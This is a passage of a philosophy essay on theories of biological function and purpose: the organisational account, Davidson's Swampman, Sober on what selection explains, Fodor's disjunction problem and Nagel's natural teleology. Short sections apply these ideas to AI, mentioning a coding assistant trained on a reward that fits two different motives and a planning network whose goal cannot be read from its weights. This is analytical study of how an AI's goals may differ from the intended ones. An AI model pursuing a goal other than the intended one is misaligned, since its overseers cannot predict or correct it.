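The organisational account, which Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others have developed since 2009, defines functions by how an organism works now. A part has a function if what it does helps maintain the organism's complex organisation, which in turn maintains the part. The heart qualifies because it circulates the blood that brings oxygen to the whole body, including the heart's own muscle. Its throbbing sound isn't a function because it doesn't help keep the body alive.

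This resembles the minimal agent that Hamidi and Deacon want to use to end the regress of evolutionary explanation. It also faces a similar problem with candle flames, since a flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax that keeps it burning. Defenders reply that functions require different parts that maintain one another, and that a flame is too uniform to have such parts.

Reproduction is a more serious difficulty. Sperm cells do nothing to keep alive the animal that makes them, yet they clearly have a function. The account could say that they maintain an organisation that extends over several generations, but Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that it then has the same structure as Wright's, because it explains parts by what they did in earlier generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pluralist position, on which biologists need one notion of function to explain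 why a trait exists and another to explain what it contributes to an organism. That seems sensible, and it would mean the accounts don't always compete.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson described the best-known test case for these accounts in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

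Swampman is assembled purely by chance. A human body contains about $7 \times 10^{27}$ atoms. If each atom needed just one bit of luck to end up in the right place, his assembly would take $7 \times 10^{27}$ bits, whereas the most generous count of random draws in the history of the universe is enough for about 375 bits. The story tests what words like "purpose" mean and doesn't describe something that might actually happen.

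| Account | What makes something purposive | Swampman in his first minute |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | It corrects its course towards an end | He has purposes, since he corrects his movements as Davidson would |
| Selected effects | Its ancestors were selected for the effect | His organs have no functions, and his brain states aren't about anything |
| Prediction | Assuming goals predicts what it does | He has goals, since assuming Davidson's goals predicts him equally well |
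| Self-maintenance | Its parts maintain the organisation that maintains them | His heart has a function as soon as it helps to keep him alive |

Davidson himself denied that Swampman has thoughts. He argued that Swampman can't recognise a friend he has never met, and that he didn't learn the word "house" from houses, so the sound means nothing when he makes it. But he added in a footnote that an object which arose by accident could think in principle, and would only need time to build up a history of contact with the world.

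Many supporters of the selected-effect account hold a stricter version, on which a brain state represents something because of what it, or the mechanism that produced it, was selected to do. Swampman's brain has no history of selection, so on this version his learning mechanisms have no functions from which new thoughts could get their content. On Garson's version, he could presumably acquire functions as he learned, since some connections in his brain would outlast others because of what they did.

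Many people find it absurd that Swampman wants nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who hope to explain the mind scientifically, in which Swampman was the most important reason for rejecting the selected-effect account of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of the account reply in two main ways.

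Some philosophers try to weaken the intuition. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to produce a copy of his old car, identical except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though it is tempting to call it broken. Neander similarly suggests that people ascribe functions to Swampman's organs out of habit, because in the real world anything so intricate has come from selection or design.

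Other replies try to show that the intuition is irrelevant. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, they were imagining some other liquid. Millikan and Neander think that representation may likewise turn out to depend by nature on history, in which case Swampman has only something that looks like it. David Papineau claims only that representations in the actual world are products of selection, so he can allow an imaginary Swampman to have thoughts. Critics doubt that such a theory can still explain what thoughts are.

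The intuition is strongest about conscious experience. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has experiences from the start. When he looks at a tomato, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which is already a thought about the world. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman is conscious. Neander and Papineau instead separate consciousness from representation.

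### An optimiser that came together by luck

Suppose a power surge scrambles the weights of a neural network and, by an enormous coincidence, makes them identical to those of a network trained to plan. Given the same inputs and hardware, the two networks would make the same plans and carry them out equally well. They would show the same number of bits of optimisation, and equally small changes could redirect them towards other targets.

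The lucky network would be exactly as dangerous as the trained one, whether or not it has real goals. A supporter of the selected-effect account may say that it has none, and that may be the right way to use the word "goal".

A network's history is still very useful evidence of its goal. People can rarely read a goal from a network's weights, but they can find out what training rewarded and reasonably guess what the network will pursue. The lucky network has no such record, so they would have to watch what it did or examine its internal states. For the same reason, a system's goal would be hard to predict if the accidental-cluster view were true.

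None of the four accounts makes such a network more likely to form. The accidental-cluster view is a claim about probability, so changing the definition of purpose can neither support nor refute it.

### Whether selection explains the traits of individuals

Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection can explain why a population is made up of individuals with a certain trait, but not why any one of them has it. He compared selection to an entrance test for a classroom that admits only children who can already read at a certain level. The test explains why everyone in the room can read, but it doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, can read, because Sam learned that from his teachers. As *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2013) puts Sober's claim, selection can't explain why an individual has its traits "rather than the very same individual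 having different traits". The explanation has to come from the genes it inherited and how it developed.

If this is right, it might seem that nothing explains why an individual organism suits its environment so well. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, considers this perhaps the most troubling consequence of the view. An animal's development explains how it came to have each trait, but not why those traits work so well together where it lives.

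Neander answered in 1988 that the classroom comparison leaves out cumulative selection. An entrance test has no effect on which children learn to read, but natural selection affects which variants can arise later. Suppose that a better eye requires two mutations, and that both would occur together in a population of a billion about once in 10 million generations. If the first is useful by itself and has spread to everyone, the second completes the pair about ten times per generation. Selection has then made the better eye arise 100 million times as often.

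Sober can accept this calculation. It shows that selection affects which individuals come into existence, but his claim concerns an individual that already exists. If selection had gone differently, that individual's parents might never have met. Many philosophers hold that nobody could have had different parents. On that view, there would have been a different individual, not the same one with worse eyes.

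As a result, how much a biological theory can explain seems to depend on a metaphysical claim about what makes someone the person they are. Birch thinks this dependence is a sign of a mistake, and argues that Sober's side uses a flawed test of explanatory relevance, based on what would have been true if things had gone differently. In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng holds that the two sides are partly answering different questions. One question is why an organism has a trait, and the other is why that very organism has it instead of lacking it.

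But Cheng also argues that Sober's claim is false as a universal rule, and gives gene transfer between living organisms as one of three kinds of counterexample. A bacterium may pick up a drug-resistance gene from a neighbour. The same bacterium could easily have lacked the gene, and it found one nearby because selection had made resistance common. Selection therefore helps to explain why that individual is resistant.

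The explanation of how goal-directed systems arise doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. Even on Sober's view, selection explains why there are populations of animals that can plan, and inheritance and development explain how each animal comes to be able to plan. His argument is also weaker when applied to the training of AI systems. A company's choice of which finished models to release is like the classroom test, because it doesn't explain why any one model is obedient. But training changes an existing network, so it can explain why that particular network plans when it might not have.

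### Whether selection can tell a trait from its companions

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the theory of natural selection itself. They concluded that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one selection favoured. For example, hearts that pump blood also throb, so animals with one trait have always had the other. A breeder could intend to select only for pumping, but natural selection has no intentions. General laws about which traits help organisms reproduce might provide another basis for distinguishing the two, but they denied that such laws exist, because which traits help depends so much on circumstances.

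An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard reply that selection for a trait depends on what the trait causes. The heart's pumping helped animals survive and its throbbing didn't, even though the two always occurred together. Sober had illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of different sizes. The smallest balls are all green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. A small ball painted red would still fall through, and a large green one wouldn't.

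The same kind of question applies to hearts. Some patients now have implanted pumps that move blood in a steady stream, leaving them with little or no pulse. These patients can live for years, whereas nobody could survive with a heart that throbbed without moving any blood. This difference exists whether or not any mind compares pumping with throbbing.

Fodor also raised a version that is harder to answer. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Suppose that the only such things in its pond are flies. One could describe the frog's goal as catching flies, food or small dark things, and its evolutionary history seems to fit all three. The choice of description matters because a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake on the first description but not on the third.

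Causal history also helps to settle what a frog's visual state represents, though not completely. Neander pointed out that the frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to nutrients. In her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan argues that it represents food, because that is what the rest of the frog needs in order to benefit from snapping. Both the detection and the feeding helped ancestral frogs survive, so the causal history doesn't clearly favour either answer. Dennett thought there needn't be a single answer for such a simple creature.

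The same uncertainty applies to the coding assistant whose two motives earned the same reward. Unlike Fodor's broader conclusion, this uncertainty doesn't cast doubt on selection as a cause. Selection and training can build the machinery that pursues a goal even if their history doesn't determine how to describe the goal. The system's behaviour in a new situation depends on its current machinery, which experiments can investigate.

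### Nagel's natural teleology

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel accepts that organisms evolved but doubts that physics, chance and natural selection are enough to explain minds. He starts from the claim that conscious experience can't be reduced to physical facts, so a theory that explains only how certain bodies and behaviours arose leaves out consciousness. He thinks it isn't enough to add that some brains happen to be conscious, because a satisfactory explanation must show why the appearance of conscious beings was to be expected.

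Nagel also believes that some things are objectively good or bad. He thinks that pain, for example, is bad in itself and that people can recognise this. Natural selection explains why animals avoid pain by the effects on injury and reproduction, and this explanation would work just as well if pain weren't really bad. The philosopher Sharon Street had concluded from such arguments that there are no values independent of what we happen to value. Nagel agrees that objective values conflict with a purely Darwinian account of our moral judgements, but because he is sure that such values exist, he concludes that the Darwinian account must be false.

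The alternative he explores is natural teleology, which doesn't involve a God. If the ordinary laws of physics leave several futures possible, a teleological law would make those that lead towards life and mind more probable than they would be under the ordinary laws alone. In biology, this could mean that some mutations were more likely to occur because they would be useful, which is the kind of bias that biologists rule out when they call variation blind.

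Critics mainly dispute what Nagel thinks needs to be explained. Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg replied in 2012 that few philosophers or scientists now expect every science to reduce to physics, so the failure of such a reduction wouldn't refute the theory of evolution. In his review, Sober objected that something can be remarkable without having been likely. Any particular hand of 13 cards has about one chance in 635 billion of being dealt, yet shuffling still explains it. A hand of all spades would make the players suspicious only because cheating is a plausible alternative that would make the hand much more likely. Nagel would need some independent reason to take teleological laws as seriously as players take cheating.

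The three parts of Nagel's argument bear on different questions. One of them, the claim that minds must have been likely, concerns how goal-directed systems arise, and existing theories can deal with much of it. EQU evolved in Avida from mutations with no bias towards it, and Ackley and Littman's agents evolved inherited standards of good and bad in the same way. Nobody knows how likely the origin of life was. But even if it took a lot of luck, this would be evidence for teleological laws only if they made life more likely, and Nagel gives no way to calculate the probability of life with or without them.

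Selection acts on what organisms do, so it can't favour a conscious animal over an unconscious one that behaves in exactly the same way. If consciousness is part of how some brains produce behaviour, an explanation of how those brains evolved will also explain why there are conscious animals, but selection can't explain consciousness if it is something extra. An account of how planners evolved doesn't have to settle which is true first.

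An account of how goals arise also cannot determine which goals are worth having. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and selection has probably favoured this because the mothers then become fertile again sooner. This explanation gives no one a reason to approve of the killing. Nagel may be right that moral truths need some other explanation, but a lion can pursue its goals effectively whether or not moral truths exist.
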